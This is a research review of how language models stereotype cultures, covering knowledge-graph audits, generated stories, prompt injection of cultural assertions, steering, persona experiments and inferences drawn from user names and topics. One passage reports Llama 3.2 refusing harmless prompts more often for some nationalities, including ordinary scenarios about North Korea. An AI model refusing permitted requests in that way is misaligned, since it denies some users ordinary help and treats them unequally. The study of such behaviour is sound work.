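In all, the annotators flagged an assertion in 23 of 480 judgements, or just under 5%. Some of the other assertions could hardly have been stereotypes because they weren't specific to the country. Only 13.4% of the Arabic assertions about Egypt were specific to it. The graph's wording may also have kept the number of flags low. Tonga and colleagues observed that GPT-4o often wrote "might" or "will likely" when it described how people react, which makes a claim weaker than an unqualified generalization.

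A sample of 30 assertions can reveal a high rate of stereotyping but is too small to rule out a moderate one. If 5% of the assertions about China were stereotyped, a random sample of 30 would contain none of them about one time in five (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21). The graph has 6,721 English assertions about China, so it could easily contain more than 300 stereotypes even if the annotators correctly found none in the sample.

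The figure for Japan is just as uncertain. It averages two people's answers, so 20% could mean that both flagged the same six assertions, or that one flagged twelve and the other none. In the first case, the 95% confidence interval would be about 8% to 39%. Each country also had its own annotators, and the Japanese pair may have been stricter than the Chinese pair. The comparison between languages is somewhat more informative because it holds the country constant. In three of the four countries, the annotators flagged more assertions in the local language than in English, and in the fourth they flagged none in either. This is a reason to be careful with collections in languages that the developers don't read.

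These percentages can't be compared directly with MANGO's scores. The Mechanical Turk workers judged short general statements on all kinds of topics, while the native speakers answered a different question about if-then links on two topics.

### Stereotypes in freely written stories

Stories show what details a model adds about a character when nobody asks it for a generalisation. For *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the AI testing company Giskard, had 23 models write about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one attribute of the main character, such as coming from Northern Africa, and one situation, such as going to a job interview. With 79 attribute values and 36 situations, each model wrote 2,844 stories per language. Three small language models then read each story and recorded 19 attributes of the main character, including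 age, religion, income and occupation.

The researchers looked for attributes that occur together more often than they should. For a fixed attribute a and an invented attribute b, they calculated

Lift(a, b) = P(b | a) / P(b)

and kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. Suppose that 3% of all characters work in agriculture, but 6% of those from sub-Saharan Africa do. The lift is then 2, and the pair counts as an association, even though 94% of the characters from that region do something else.

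This procedure produced 1,580 associations. The researchers showed them to 247 people living in Britain, and about eight people rated each one. They called an association harmful if the median rater agreed that it reinforces a harmful stereotype. Every model produced harmful associations, from 20 for MiniMax M2.5 to 45 for Gemini 3 Flash, and around 200 benign ones. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Twelve of the 23 models linked working in business, finance or law with being Jewish.

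About 15% of the associations were harmful. This is a share of associations, not of stories, and it apparently counts an association again for every model that produces it. In *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*, a post on Giskard's website, Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026) give a lower figure of 7.5%, or 118 harmful associations out of 1,580. They also list the link between high income and being Jewish as common to all 23 models, whereas the paper reports it in ten.

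Several features of the method limit what the numbers mean:

- The prompt asked for many details about the character's socio-economic background in about 200 words, which pushes a model towards quick characterisation.
- The researchers checked the automatic profiles by hand on only 30 stories, in English and French. The software contradicted the human reader on 4.8% of attributes overall and on 10% for religion.
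- Raters saw only the pairs of attributes, not the stories. They classed the link between poor health and disability as harmful, and the link between being a child and being homeless as benign.
- Nine in ten raters were White, and all lived in one country. Le Jeune and colleagues chose a uniform panel to get consistent ratings, and accept that it will have missed stereotypes that are known only elsewhere.

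The results also concern class more than culture, since most harmful associations involve occupation, education, employment or income. Of the fifty associations that raters found most harmful, five involve a region of origin, such as the link between Oceania and little schooling, and eight involve a religion. None of the fifty concerns food, manners or ceremonies, which are the usual subjects of cultural assertions.

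When the same 23 models rated the associations for harm, their average ratings correlated fairly well with the human ones (a rank correlation of 0.62), yet every model had produced associations that it rated as harmful. A model can therefore identify a stereotype and still reproduce it in its writing. This is possible because a single story about a Jewish banker may be unobjectionable, and the stereotype appears only when bankers are Jewish too often across thousands of stories. Prompts that forbade stereotypical depictions led to fewer harmful associations, while prompts that asked for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference. MANGO's published prompts contain neither instruction.

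Harmful associations also vary with the language of the prompt. A model typically produced about half of them in only one or two of the ten languages. Stories in English tended to portray Latin American immigrants as poorly educated, while a different stereotype about immigrants recurred across Western European languages. This variation fits the differences between languages in the knowledge graph. A developer who audits a collection in English therefore learns little about what the same model would write in Hindi or Arabic.

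### Cultural markers in children's stories

In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories*, Bhatt, Vijay and colleagues (2026) studied whether models change the story for each country or only the names and props. They asked five models, all older or smaller than the best of 2026, for children's stories on 125 topics, each time for a child of one of 193 nationalities.

To find out, they trained a classifier to guess the nationality from the text. It was almost perfect for stories by GPT-4o Mini, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and completeness) of 0.968, where guessing would give 0.005. They then ranked words by how strongly each one is associated with a nationality, using a normalised logarithm of the same ratio as the lift above, and masked the top-ranked words in steps. The classifier did no better than guessing once they had masked 11% of the vocabulary.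 Across the five models, this share ranged from 9% to 17%.

The remaining text was often a stock phrase. Stories for all 193 nationalities included a young boy with a typical local name who loved to play baseball, cricket, hockey or soccer, depending on the country. One South Korean school in the stories was named after the hanbok, a traditional dress.

The numbers do not fully support the conclusion that the stories share a single template. The classifier was trained on complete stories, so it may have failed on masked ones only because it relied on the masked words. Masking did make stories for different nationalities more alike, but their overlap was very low to begin with. For GPT-4o Mini, the average overlap in four-word sequences rose from 1.6% to 2.1%. Some differences also remained after masking, since stories for the same nationality were still more similar to one another than to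 stories for other nationalities.

The evidence on stereotypes in this study is thin. Bhatt and colleagues compared the marker words with the stereotypes in SeeGULL and report that the markers for 19 countries, mostly in Africa and West Asia, are offensive on average. But that average covers only the markers that matched a stereotype, and very few did. The highest share for GPT-4o Mini was 1.9%, for Australia, and only 61 countries had any match. The ten highest offensiveness scores for this model, such as 3.667 for Tunisia and Syria, are all multiples of one third, which is what one matched word scored by three raters would produce. Matching also ignores context, so a story that mocks a prejudice counts the same as one that repeats it.

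Models may make more errors about culture in stories than in direct statements. *TALES* (2025) had 108 annotators from 71 regions of India read stories by six models about the annotators' own cultures. They found misrepresentations in every model's stories, especially about social practices, norms and food. Stories in Indian languages and stories about lesser-known regions had more of them. But when the researchers turned the errors into questions, the models answered with surprisingly high accuracy. MANGO's prompts are more like questions than requests for stories, so its assertions may be more accurate than the same model's stories.

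### Why generated statements drift towards stereotypes

A likely cause is that people write down what strikes them and leave out what they take for granted. Travellers to Japan describe a bow or an unusual dish, but few mention an ordinary family argument. A model trained on such text learns more about what makes a country notable than about its daily life. In *StereoTales*, a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models, which also suggests that the associations come from similar training text, though this remains an inference.

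Prompts can strengthen the effect. MANGO's examples contrast two cultures, and what stands out about a group depends on the group it is compared with. The absence of tipping in Japan stands out in a comparison with the United States, but not in one with China, where tipping is also unusual. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) found that when the position that most distinguished an American political group from its opponents was not the one its members most often held, models exaggerated towards the distinctive position. The study did not test cultures, but asking a model to contrast them would probably lead to similar exaggeration.

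When models estimate norms in numbers, they make societies look too similar rather than exaggerating their differences. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with survey results for 150 everyday scenarios. It divided the spread of each model's estimates across societies by the spread of the survey averages, so a ratio of 1 would mean the model got the size of the differences right. All four models scored below 0.5, and correcting for sampling error in the survey barely changed this.

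The two results may be compatible. A model can stay close to a general average when asked for an estimate, but it has to name a difference when asked for a contrast, even if there is no large one. The children's stories have both features, with similar plots and conspicuous local props. If this explanation is right, developers could reduce stereotyping by asking for shared customs as well as differences. Researchers could test it directly by asking one model about the same norms in both ways and comparing its answers with a survey.

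Uneven coverage is another cause of stereotyping. *Entangled in Representations* (2025) attributes severe geographic imbalances in models' cultural knowledge to mostly Western training text. MANGO has only 101 assertions about Inuit communities, against more than 9,000 about the United States. Many of the American ones probably exist because GPT-3.5 contrasted other cultures with the United States, as it did for tipping. Other assertions are likely to qualify a sweeping claim about Americans. But there may be only one assertion about Inuit life on a given subject, and software that looks for the closest match will select it every time. MANGO also groups many different peoples under the label "Amazonian tribes", which has 143 assertions.

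More coverage does not necessarily mean fewer stereotypes. MANGO has more assertions about Japan than about India, although India has over ten times as many people. Models other than GPT-3.5 also favor Japan. In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) examined which countries models bring up unprompted. According to *AI也沉迷動漫？*, a Taiwanese news report by 吳 (2026), they asked eight models more than 30,000 open questions about culture in 24 languages. The models mostly referred to countries where people speak the language of the question. Among other countries, six of the eight models tended to mention Japan, which led in seven of eleven topics. After instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, the models favored Japan and the United States more and mentioned most other countries less.

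Yet Japan also had the most flagged assertions in the knowledge graph. In the children's stories, too, the countries whose markers most often matched a stereotype were mainly those with widely used languages, such as Australia, the United States and India. The few matches for less-covered countries were more often offensive. These results may mean that models repeat many mild clichés about countries that appear often in their training text, and fewer but harsher ones about other countries.

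In *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models*, Qadri, Davani and colleagues (2025) distinguish omission, where a culture does not appear at all, from simplification, where only one side of it appears. An audit of single sentences cannot detect either. They had a model write 2,500 descriptions of 50 cities and asked crowdworkers which themes each one contained. Descriptions of African cities mentioned the economy more often than those of cities on any other continent, and mentioned culture less often than those of European or American cities. Even so, they mentioned culture slightly more often than the economy (21% against 20%).

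To test for omission, researchers asked applications built on language models which city someone with a given interest, such as art or spirituality, should visit. The 280 answers named no city in eight of the world's 22 sub-regions, including the Caribbean and Western, Eastern and Central Africa. Southern Asia came up mainly for spirituality. The answers also simplified regions that came up often. For example, every recommendation for Northern Europe was London.

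In one of the model's descriptions, oil production is the main industry of Luanda, the capital of Angola. A rater would have no reason to mark that sentence as a stereotype. But if a collection had little else on Angola, a chatbot prompted with it would keep mentioning oil, even after the stereotyped sentences were deleted.

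## What does cultural information in a prompt do to the replies?

A stored assertion affects users only through the replies a chatbot writes with it. Several teams have compared replies with and without injected assertions, but they mostly asked which replies raters liked or whether the answers were correct. Most of the evidence on stereotyping in replies comes from experiments that give the model a cultural cue and no assertion. The cue may be a sentence such as "I live in Turkey", an instruction to answer as a Zambian, or a profile of the user. Harm from these cues is only indirect evidence about injection, because the model has to supply its own claim about the culture instead of using one the developer chose.

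### What raters prefer

Nguyen and colleagues tested MANGO's assertions in two tasks. In the first, GPT-3.5, Mistral Medium and Google's Bard each wrote the next line of 100 conversations like the one about the tip in Tokyo, once with assertions in the prompt and once without. Three Mechanical Turk workers saw each pair of lines in random order and picked the better one, or a tie, on five criteria. The workers significantly preferred the lines with assertions overall for all three models, and found them more specific and culturally sensitive. They also found Bard's lines more natural and consistent with assertions than without.

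In the second task, GPT-3.5 wrote whole dialogues for 100 scenes. The preferences were weaker:

| Criterion | Preferred without assertions | Preferred with assertions | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | 39.3% | 38.7% | 22.0% |
| Consistency | 21.0% | 22.7% | 56.3% |
| Specificity | 36.7% | 43.0% | 20.3% |
| Cultural sensitivity | 22.7% | 28.3% | 49.0% |
| Overall quality | 40.7% | 44.7% | 14.7% |

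The lead in overall quality is 12 of 300 judgements (134 against 122). If the judgements were independent, chance alone would produce a gap this large about half the time, and a gap as large as the one in cultural sensitivity (85 against 68) about one time in five. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes mainly from the first task.

That task also suited injection, because every scene brought two cultures together and the researchers used only scenes for which the software found a sufficiently similar assertion. A Kenyan who asks a chatbot for help with a spreadsheet needs no assertion about Kenya, and the test can't show how adding one would affect the reply.

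The source of the assertions made no detectable difference. When GPT-3.5 wrote lines with MANGO's assertions and with CANDLE's, raters preferred each version in 46.0% of cases overall. The test had only 100 scenes, so it could have missed a modest difference.

### A birthday in Tokyo

One published example shows what such ratings can miss. Ali, from Tunisia, wants to celebrate his birthday while visiting Tokyo. Hiroshi, a new Japanese friend, has suggested a meal at an izakaya, a kind of pub, and Ali proposes going to Shibuya afterward for the nightlife. When the prompt contained no assertion, GPT-3.5 had Hiroshi agree and praise the neon-lit streets.

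For the other version, the software added an assertion that birthdays in Japan involve "symbolic rituals", special food, traditional ceremonies and presents. Hiroshi then proposed following some Japanese birthday traditions by praying for good luck at a shrine and doing omikuji, a fortune-telling ritual, before going to Shibuya. All three raters preferred this reply overall and found it more specific. Two found it more culturally sensitive, and the third rated the two replies equal on this. Only one thought the plain reply flowed more naturally.

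The assertion is doubtful. Japan has ceremonies for certain ages, such as the shrine visit for children of three, five and seven, but an ordinary birthday there is more likely to involve a cake and presents. Visitors to a shrine can draw an omikuji on any day of the year. Nguyen and colleagues cite no source for it, and establishing how misleading the assertion is would take a survey of how people in Japan spend their birthdays.

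GPT-3.5 also turned the assertion's vague phrase about rituals into a definite religious activity, adding shrines and fortune-telling, which the assertion doesn't mention. A reviewer who read only the stored assertion would not have seen that claim, so removing problematic assertions doesn't guarantee acceptable replies. The scene gives no sign that Hiroshi is religious or fond of ceremonies. The reply gives him those interests because he is Japanese, which makes it a stereotype, although a friendly one.

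None of the five criteria covers the accuracy of a reply. The raters' instructions define cultural sensitivity as showing respect for and understanding of the cultures. Someone who knows little about Japanese birthdays can judge only whether a reply sounds respectful and informed. Any concrete detail, true or false, makes a reply more specific. About 41% of the workers in this task called themselves very familiar with the cultures, and 11% called themselves unfamiliar.

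Cultural additions to prompts have impressed raters from the cultures themselves less. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues had nine people from each of ten countries rate how culturally informed stories set in their own country were, on a scale from 0 to 4. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the stories with no additions, with entries from a store of cultural statements, or with text from a web search. The scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.827), even though the additions sometimes made stories more specific. For example, stories about a shared meal in Mexico named many more dishes and games. With web search, Gemini sometimes summarised the topic instead of telling a story, which put that method at a disadvantage, but this doesn't explain why the stored statements brought no significant gain.

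Tonga and colleagues had two annotators per country rate English stories set in China, Indonesia and Egypt for cultural relevance on a ten-point scale. Adding five MANGO assertions raised the average score across three models and the three countries by only 0.2 points, with changes ranging from −0.7 to +0.7. Adding a single if-then chain from their own knowledge graph raised it by 1.1. The annotators evidently valued cultural material, but a connected sequence of actions helped a story more than five separate facts. This is plausible for stories, which need a plot, but may not apply to everyday advice.

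### Accuracy on questions about culture

Questions with known answers better test whether injection makes a model more accurate. Tonga and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions, IndoCulture on 11 Indonesian provinces and ArabCulture on 13 Arab countries. Each question offers three ways to complete a description of an everyday situation, so guessing gives 33.3%. With five MANGO assertions in the prompt, the average accuracy of twelve small models rose by 0.6 percentage points on IndoCulture and fell by 1.3 on ArabCulture.

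These averages combine two rather different results. Nine of the models were base models, which have only learned to predict text. The other three had also gone through instruction tuning, as chatbots do.

| Models | Average change on IndoCulture | Average change on ArabCulture |
|---|---|---|
| Nine base models | +1.2 | +1.3 |
| Three instruction-tuned models | −1.0 | −8.8 |

On ArabCulture, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B fell from 49.3% to 35.4%, barely better than guessing, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B fell from 57.3% to 47.0%. The models most like a chatbot did worse on both sets, but three models are too few to establish a rule, and all twelve are far smaller than the models behind leading chatbots.

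Poorly matched assertions are a likely cause. In a similar test of social norms, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues found that the retrieved text was often about the right country but the wrong situation, or the reverse, and could lead the model to a wrong answer. Having the model check each text for relevance first helped only a little. The questions in the two sets are also about particular provinces and countries, and a sentence about "Indonesia" or "Middle Eastern countries" may point to the wrong province or country.

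Adding cultural information to a prompt can help when it supplies a missing fact. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues asked for the most popular sports team in Ethiopia, with "coffee" as one option. Gemini chose Real Madrid, but with web search it correctly chose "coffee", which stands for the Ethiopian Coffee club. Search raised its accuracy on all questions about Ethiopia from 60.3% to 74.2%, while the best version of the store reached only 62.9%.

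### A missing fact or a missing reminder?

Some versions of the store also led to the right answer about the Ethiopian team, although none of the retrieved texts mentioned it. In one case the only text was about Ethiopian sport in general, which may simply have led the model to choose something Ethiopian. If so, injection helps partly by pointing the model to the culture, and the content of the assertion matters less.

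*LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (June 2026) supports this explanation. In its test conversations, users reveal their country through details such as the name of a local shop or the format of a phone number, then ask about a picture, for instance what temperature a thermometer shows. A good answer uses that country's units. After one detail, the best model from each family named the country correctly about 80% of the time, and after two, almost always. Their choice of units improved much more slowly as details were added.

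Telling models to work out the user's background and answer accordingly largely closed this gap in the bigger models, without any added facts about units, but smaller models still fell short. This suggests testing a prompt that tells the model to consider both people's customs but contains no assertions about them, a control that MANGO's tests lacked. If raters liked those replies just as much, a developer could get the same benefit without a collection of assertions, but could no longer inspect the claims before the model makes them.

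Units of measurement are an easy case, because each country has a standard and adapting to it requires no assumptions about anyone's character. But customs vary within a country, so a model that applied its cultural knowledge more readily would also stereotype people more readily.

Naming a culture in the prompt may be unnecessary when the context already makes it clear. In *Is It Bad to Work All the Time?* (2025), people from the United States, India, Iran and China rated social norms that GPT-4 had written about film plots. They judged these norms to be about as accurate as norms written by people, though slightly less so for China. Naming the country in the prompt seems to have made little difference, perhaps because the plots gave GPT-4 enough cues.

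### Stereotyping after injection

No published study appears to have compared stereotyping in a chatbot's open-ended replies with and without AI-generated cultural assertions in the prompt. Nguyen et al. and Tonga et al. checked the assertions for stereotypes but not the replies, which they assessed for quality.

The closest test is another experiment by Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues. They used about 4,600 multiple-choice questions that describe a person by a stereotyped trait and ask for the person's nationality. One question describes someone as "a fighter" and offers Albanian, Afghan, Filipino and Guyanese. The only correct response is a question mark, for "unsure". Gemini did best when nothing was added to the prompt. It chose the stereotyped nationality significantly more often when the prompt included text from a web search. With entries from the store, it still did relatively well,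 although the store included SeeGULL, the dataset of stereotypes on which the test is based. GPT-4o mini and the open model OLMo 2 did much worse than Gemini.

This result suggests a risk from web search more than from stored assertions. Search may return pages that state a stereotype as fact, which could make a model more likely to pick that option. The questions also give a trait and ask for a nationality, whereas in ordinary use a chatbot with an injected assertion starts from a nationality and may infer a trait. A model could learn to refuse to guess nationalities from traits but still guess traits from a nationality, for example whenever a Japanese user mentions a birthday.

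### Country names and more uniform stories

Developers add a country name to prompts because it can make replies fit the local culture. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but when the question mentioned Japan, where most pumpkins are green, it answered "green". Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, measured this effect by asking models which of two options, such as a Turkish and an American first name, was more likely for the user. For questions about Turkey, Gemma 2 9B chose the local option 56% of the time when only the language indicated the culture, and 91% of the time when the prompt also said "I live in Turkey".

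To look for side effects, Veselovsky and colleagues gave five models 24 open requests, mostly for short pieces of writing such as a story about a boy and his kite or a letter from a pirate. Each model answered every request 30 times with the country name and 30 times without it, in each of five languages. The researchers then calculated the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of answers to the same request. Adding the country name raised this average from 0.337 to 0.368 for Gemma 2 9B and by similar amounts for three other models. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.317 to 0.324, about the size of the statistical error.

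Some of this increase is expected when replies adapt successfully to a culture. One of the requests was for a recipe for a local dish, and thirty Turkish recipes will resemble one another more than thirty recipes from various places. A measure of overall similarity can't distinguish this from replies that repeat the same stereotyped details, such as a boy with a kite in a bazaar.

The evidence that a country name also makes the texts more stereotyped is weaker. GPT-4o compared pairs of texts and more often judged the one written with the country name to be more stereotypical. But GPT-4o had written some of the texts, and it may treat any visible local detail as a stereotype. Nobody from the five cultures rated the texts, and Veselovsky and colleagues say a study with people from these cultures would be a better test.

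They also tried to adapt the model without changing the prompt. As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every word as a vector of activations. The researchers averaged these activations for prompts with a country name and for the same prompts without it. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector v, which they then added to the activations h while the model wrote its answer:

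h′ = h + αv

α sets the strength of the steering. Gemma's texts in Bengali, French, Russian and Turkish had an average similarity of 0.342 with no country name, 0.380 with one, and 0.351 with steering. Steering raised similarity only about a quarter as much as the country name did. GPT-4o also rated the steered texts less stereotypical and more faithful to the culture.

Steering also adapted the answers less than naming the country did. Averaged over four kinds of question, the model chose the local option 59% of the time with no country name, 73% with steering, and 89% with the country name. Part of the gain in variety may therefore come from weaker adaptation, and a fairer comparison would adjust the steering until both methods produced equally local answers. Another drawback for developers worried about stereotypes is that steering uses a vector of activations, which contains no sentences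 for a reviewer to read and reject.

### Emotions by nationality

Telling a chatbot to speak as a person from a particular country encourages generalisation more directly. In *From Anger to Joy*, Kamruzzaman, Al Monsur and colleagues (2025) told four smaller models to answer as someone from one of 110 countries and name the main emotion they would feel in each of 7,665 situations. The situations came from an international survey in which people described events that had made them feel joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame or guilt. For a big fight with one's parents, Gemma 2 answered "anger" as an American and "sadness" as a Zambian.

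The event stayed the same, so any consistent difference came from the nationality. Shame appeared more often for countries in Asia and the Pacific, fear and joy for African countries, and frustration and disgust for Eastern Europe. Most of these regional differences were statistically significant. The models' answers often did not match those of real respondents from the same countries, especially for negative emotions.

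The reasons models gave are more revealing than the counts. Llama 3.2, for example, treated an American as an individual but a Chinese person and an Indian as products of their culture. Given a scenario about a heated discussion with a spouse over a new house, it answered as a Chinese person that it would feel shame, and cited harmony and Confucian values. As an Indian, it said such discussions would be common because of family expectations. As an American, it said it would be anxious about how the argument might affect the relationship, and mentioned no American values.

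Llama 3.2 also refused to answer more often for some nationalities, with a rate of 6.0% for Asia and the Pacific against 3.3% for Latin America and the Caribbean. For North Korea, it refused even prompts about harmless events, such as getting into a crowded bus. Caution about stereotypes can lead to unequal treatment if it makes a chatbot less willing to discuss ordinary life in certain countries.

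Some of the effect may come from the prompt's instruction to stay "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity", which practically amounts to a request for a typical Zambian. A chatbot that talks to a Zambian user has no such instruction, and a statement about a custom added to its prompt is narrower than an assigned identity. The experiment shows which stereotypes the models can draw on, but not how often they would appear in a normal conversation.

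### Profiles and the pull towards the group

Some personalised systems describe the user instead of naming a country. In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.1, with profiles of 1,000 people who had answered the World Values Survey, a long-running international questionnaire. Each profile gave the person's age, education, occupation, continent and social class, and whether they were an immigrant. The model then chose answers to suit the person on 55 questions, such as how important friends are or whether competition is harmful.

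The first measure, value alignment, is the correlation between the model's 55 answers and the person's own, averaged over everyone. GPT-5.1 scored 0.584 without the profile, when it received the same prompt for every person, and 0.613 with it. The score without the profile is already high partly because people everywhere agree on many of the questions, and because some scales run to 4 while others run to 10.

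The second measure, which Zhong and colleagues call the homogenization rate, compares distances from the middle of a group:

H = share of people for whom ‖m − c‖ < ‖h − c‖

Here m is the model's answers, h is the person's own answers, and c is the centre of the group, made up of the median answer to each question. Suppose a retired teacher's answers are 9 units from the centre for people with her level of education. If the model's answers for her are 5 units from that centre, she counts towards H, because the model has made her seem more typical than she is.

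For GPT-5.1 with profiles, H averaged 80.8% over the six attributes. The human baseline is 50%, because if another randomly chosen member of the group stands in for the model, either person is equally likely to be nearer the centre. Zhong and colleagues also shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. For five of the seven models, H was significantly higher with the true labels than with shuffled ones on all six attributes, so these models' answers were moving towards the person's own groups and not just towards the middle of the scale.

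Without a profile, GPT-5.1 cannot distinguish one person from another, so it gives one set of answers for everybody. Profiles replace that set with one for each type of person, so they don't erase differences the model would otherwise reflect. Even so, the model's answers within a group varied only about 55% as much as people's did.

Another condition replaced the profile with a conversation about careers or investments. GPT-5 played the user and revealed the same facts over up to five turns.

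| What GPT-5.1 received | Value alignment | Homogenization rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.584 | – |
| Profile | 0.613 | 80.8% |
| Conversation about careers | 0.539 | 20.7% |
| Conversation about investments | 0.574 | 44.1% |

The average rate for the conversations was 32.4%, which Zhong and colleagues take as a sign that conversations preserve individuality better than labels do. But a low rate is not a success on its own. The alignment scores for the conversations were lower than the score with no information at all. The model's answers moved away from the centre of the group without moving closer to the person, as they would if the conversation had merely added noise. Llama 3.1 8B had a rate of only 28.0% with profiles, which the researchers attribute to its failure to use them.

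The comparison is harder to interpret because the prompts differed and the effect of length was abrupt. The profile prompt asked for a personalised response, while the conversation prompt told the model to adopt the user's perspective. In career conversations, GPT-5.1's rate was 85.1% after one turn, 80.5% after three and 23.6% after five, even though the first turn already contained 71% of the words about the user's background. In tests on 80 real conversations, answers from three of four models also moved away from the group centres, but the tests measured only that distance, so they don't show whether the answers got closer to what the users thought.

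### Is the group average simply the best guess?

A defender of profiles can reply that a model that knows only someone's group ought to answer with the group's average. The mathematics is on the defender's side. Suppose that answers in a group have mean μ and variance σ². If the model guesses g for a person whose true answer is X, the expected squared error is

E[(X − g)²] = σ² + (μ − g)²

which is smallest when g = μ. A guess copied from a random member of the group has an expected squared error of 2σ², twice as much. Yet the random copy would have a homogenization rate of 50%, the supposed ideal, while the best guess would score close to 100%. Likewise, the host who always expects a guest from country A to take off her shoes is right 60% of the time, but one who varies the guess in the same proportions is right only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

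A high rate therefore doesn't prove that the model made a mistake. Even a model with some real insight into a person should place its answer between the person's likely view and the group average, and that answer would count as homogenized under H.

Other results are harder to defend as good guessing. The profile lowered Qwen2.5-7B's alignment from 0.599 to 0.550, yet its homogenization rate was 69.4%. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups, by a factor of up to 1.77, whereas accurate averages would give a factor of 1. GPT-5.1's factor was 0.95, so its results are easier to defend as good guessing than those of most of the other models.

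The defence also assumes that little is known about the person, and a good guess should change with new evidence. Zhong and colleagues tested this by adding value anchors to GPT-5.1's prompt. These are short statements drawn from the person's own survey answers, for example that the user strongly values family or is sceptical of government. The homogenization rate rose from 81.4% to 93.3%, although such evidence should make the answers more individual. This is possibly because many anchors express views typical of the group, so they reinforced the effect of the profile. The researchers call the result preliminary. They tested one model, kept the profile in the prompt, and reported no alignment score for this condition, so the answers may have become more accurate as well as more typical.

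Whether a cultural assertion improves a reply depends largely on whether the reply requires a guess about the user. If a traveller asks about tipping in Japan, the common practice there is the right answer whatever the traveller's own habits are. But if a Japanese user asks how to celebrate a birthday, the answer depends on their own tastes, and replies based on the average will fail the same minority every time. Unlike a model in a survey experiment, which has to commit to an answer, a chatbot can offer several suggestions or ask the user what they would enjoy.

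## How does a system decide which culture applies to a user?

The system retrieves assertions about a culture based on a cue in the prompt, without checking whether they fit the user. That cue may be poor evidence about the user, so an accurate assertion about Japanese birthdays can still make a reply worse if the user has never lived in Japan.

### Where the cues come from

The clearest cue is a statement such as "I grew up in Brazil", but most cues are less direct. A name can enter the prompt when a user asks for help with a CV or an email, or when the chatbot has stored it. *Presumed Cultural Identity* (Pawar, Arora and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis which found that the user's name was the most common item in ChatGPT's memory. Location can enter without the user typing it, and *Tutoring Large Language Models to be Domain-adaptive, Precise and Safe* (2026) notes that ChatGPT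 uses location to make conversations more relevant. It also points out that some topics imply a culture. For example, a question about drinking alcohol during Ramadan implies a Muslim context, although the person asking may be a tourist.

Stored memory carries such cues from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) set up new ChatGPT accounts and gave them opinions typical of Republican or Democratic voters in the United States. It was hard to predict what ChatGPT would save. It stored nothing when the researchers repeated the same statements ten times, but saved a view on abortion after eight messages of discussion and then a view on diversity programmes at the first mention. In new conversations on other subjects, the Republican account's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more, and the Democratic account's mentioned "democracy"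 and "global" more. The comparison covers only eight questions and concerns politics, but a remembered hobby or dish could plausibly affect later answers in the same way.

### Names and languages

Pawar and colleagues tested 900 first names, 30 from each of 30 countries. They put a name in the system prompt and asked for suggestions about food, clothing, traditions and rituals. Another model then judged which of about 360,000 replies favoured a particular culture. The bias score is the share of replies that favour a culture when the prompt contains a name from that culture, minus the share that favour it when the prompt contains no name.

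With Korean or Russian names, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's replies that favoured the matching country rose by 40 to 50 percentage points. For Brazilian, Irish and Filipino names, some models scored below zero, meaning that the names made suggestions from the matching country less common. One reason may be that many popular Brazilian names are also common elsewhere. Maria scored 11.5% for Mexico and 3.0% for Brazil. Jun scored 19.5% for Japan, 10.1% for China and 2.8% for the Philippines.

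The judging model's labels matched those of human annotators on 95% of 300 sampled replies, but this is weaker evidence of its accuracy if most of the sample showed no bias. Questions with the word "tradition" also produced far more biased replies than others, and a cultural answer to such questions is almost expected. But *Yuki Gets Sushi, David Gets Steak?* (Wei, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports racial and gender biases in the meals that models recommend, so the topic of food may be enough by itself to produce biased replies.

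The language of a prompt has less predictable effects. For *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) gave three models ten personal dilemmas, such as whether to accept an arranged marriage, for users from ten countries. The prompts varied in language and in whether they included a sentence such as "I am from India". Two other models scored the advice from 1 (group-oriented) to 5 (individualist). When the prompt stated the country, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more group-oriented and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's advice. A developer can't assume that a prompt in Portuguese will bring the advice closer to Brazilian values.

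### When topics outweigh what the user says

Most other experiments on cues concern race, gender and age in the United States, so they are indirect evidence about national cultures. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) used software to write the user's side of 14,000 conversations with three small models. In each conversation, the simulated user introduced themselves, with or without stating their identity, and then asked for advice in six more messages. These messages mentioned either neutral things, such as bread, or things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup for Asian users.

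The researchers examined the models' assumptions about the user with linear probes, simple classifiers trained to detect a piece of information in a model's internal activations. When the user stated no race but talked about stereotypically Asian things, the probe for Gemma 2 9B classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. When the user asked directly, "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. But the assumption appeared in responses to indirect requests. When asked for a story about the user at a festival of "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

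Stating an identity helped, but not always. In other conversations, the user stated one identity and then raised topics associated with another. In Gemma, the stereotype prevailed when the user said they were White or non-binary, and when the topics were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic. In these cases, the probe predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. In Llama and OLMo 2, the stated identity prevailed more often, except for gender.

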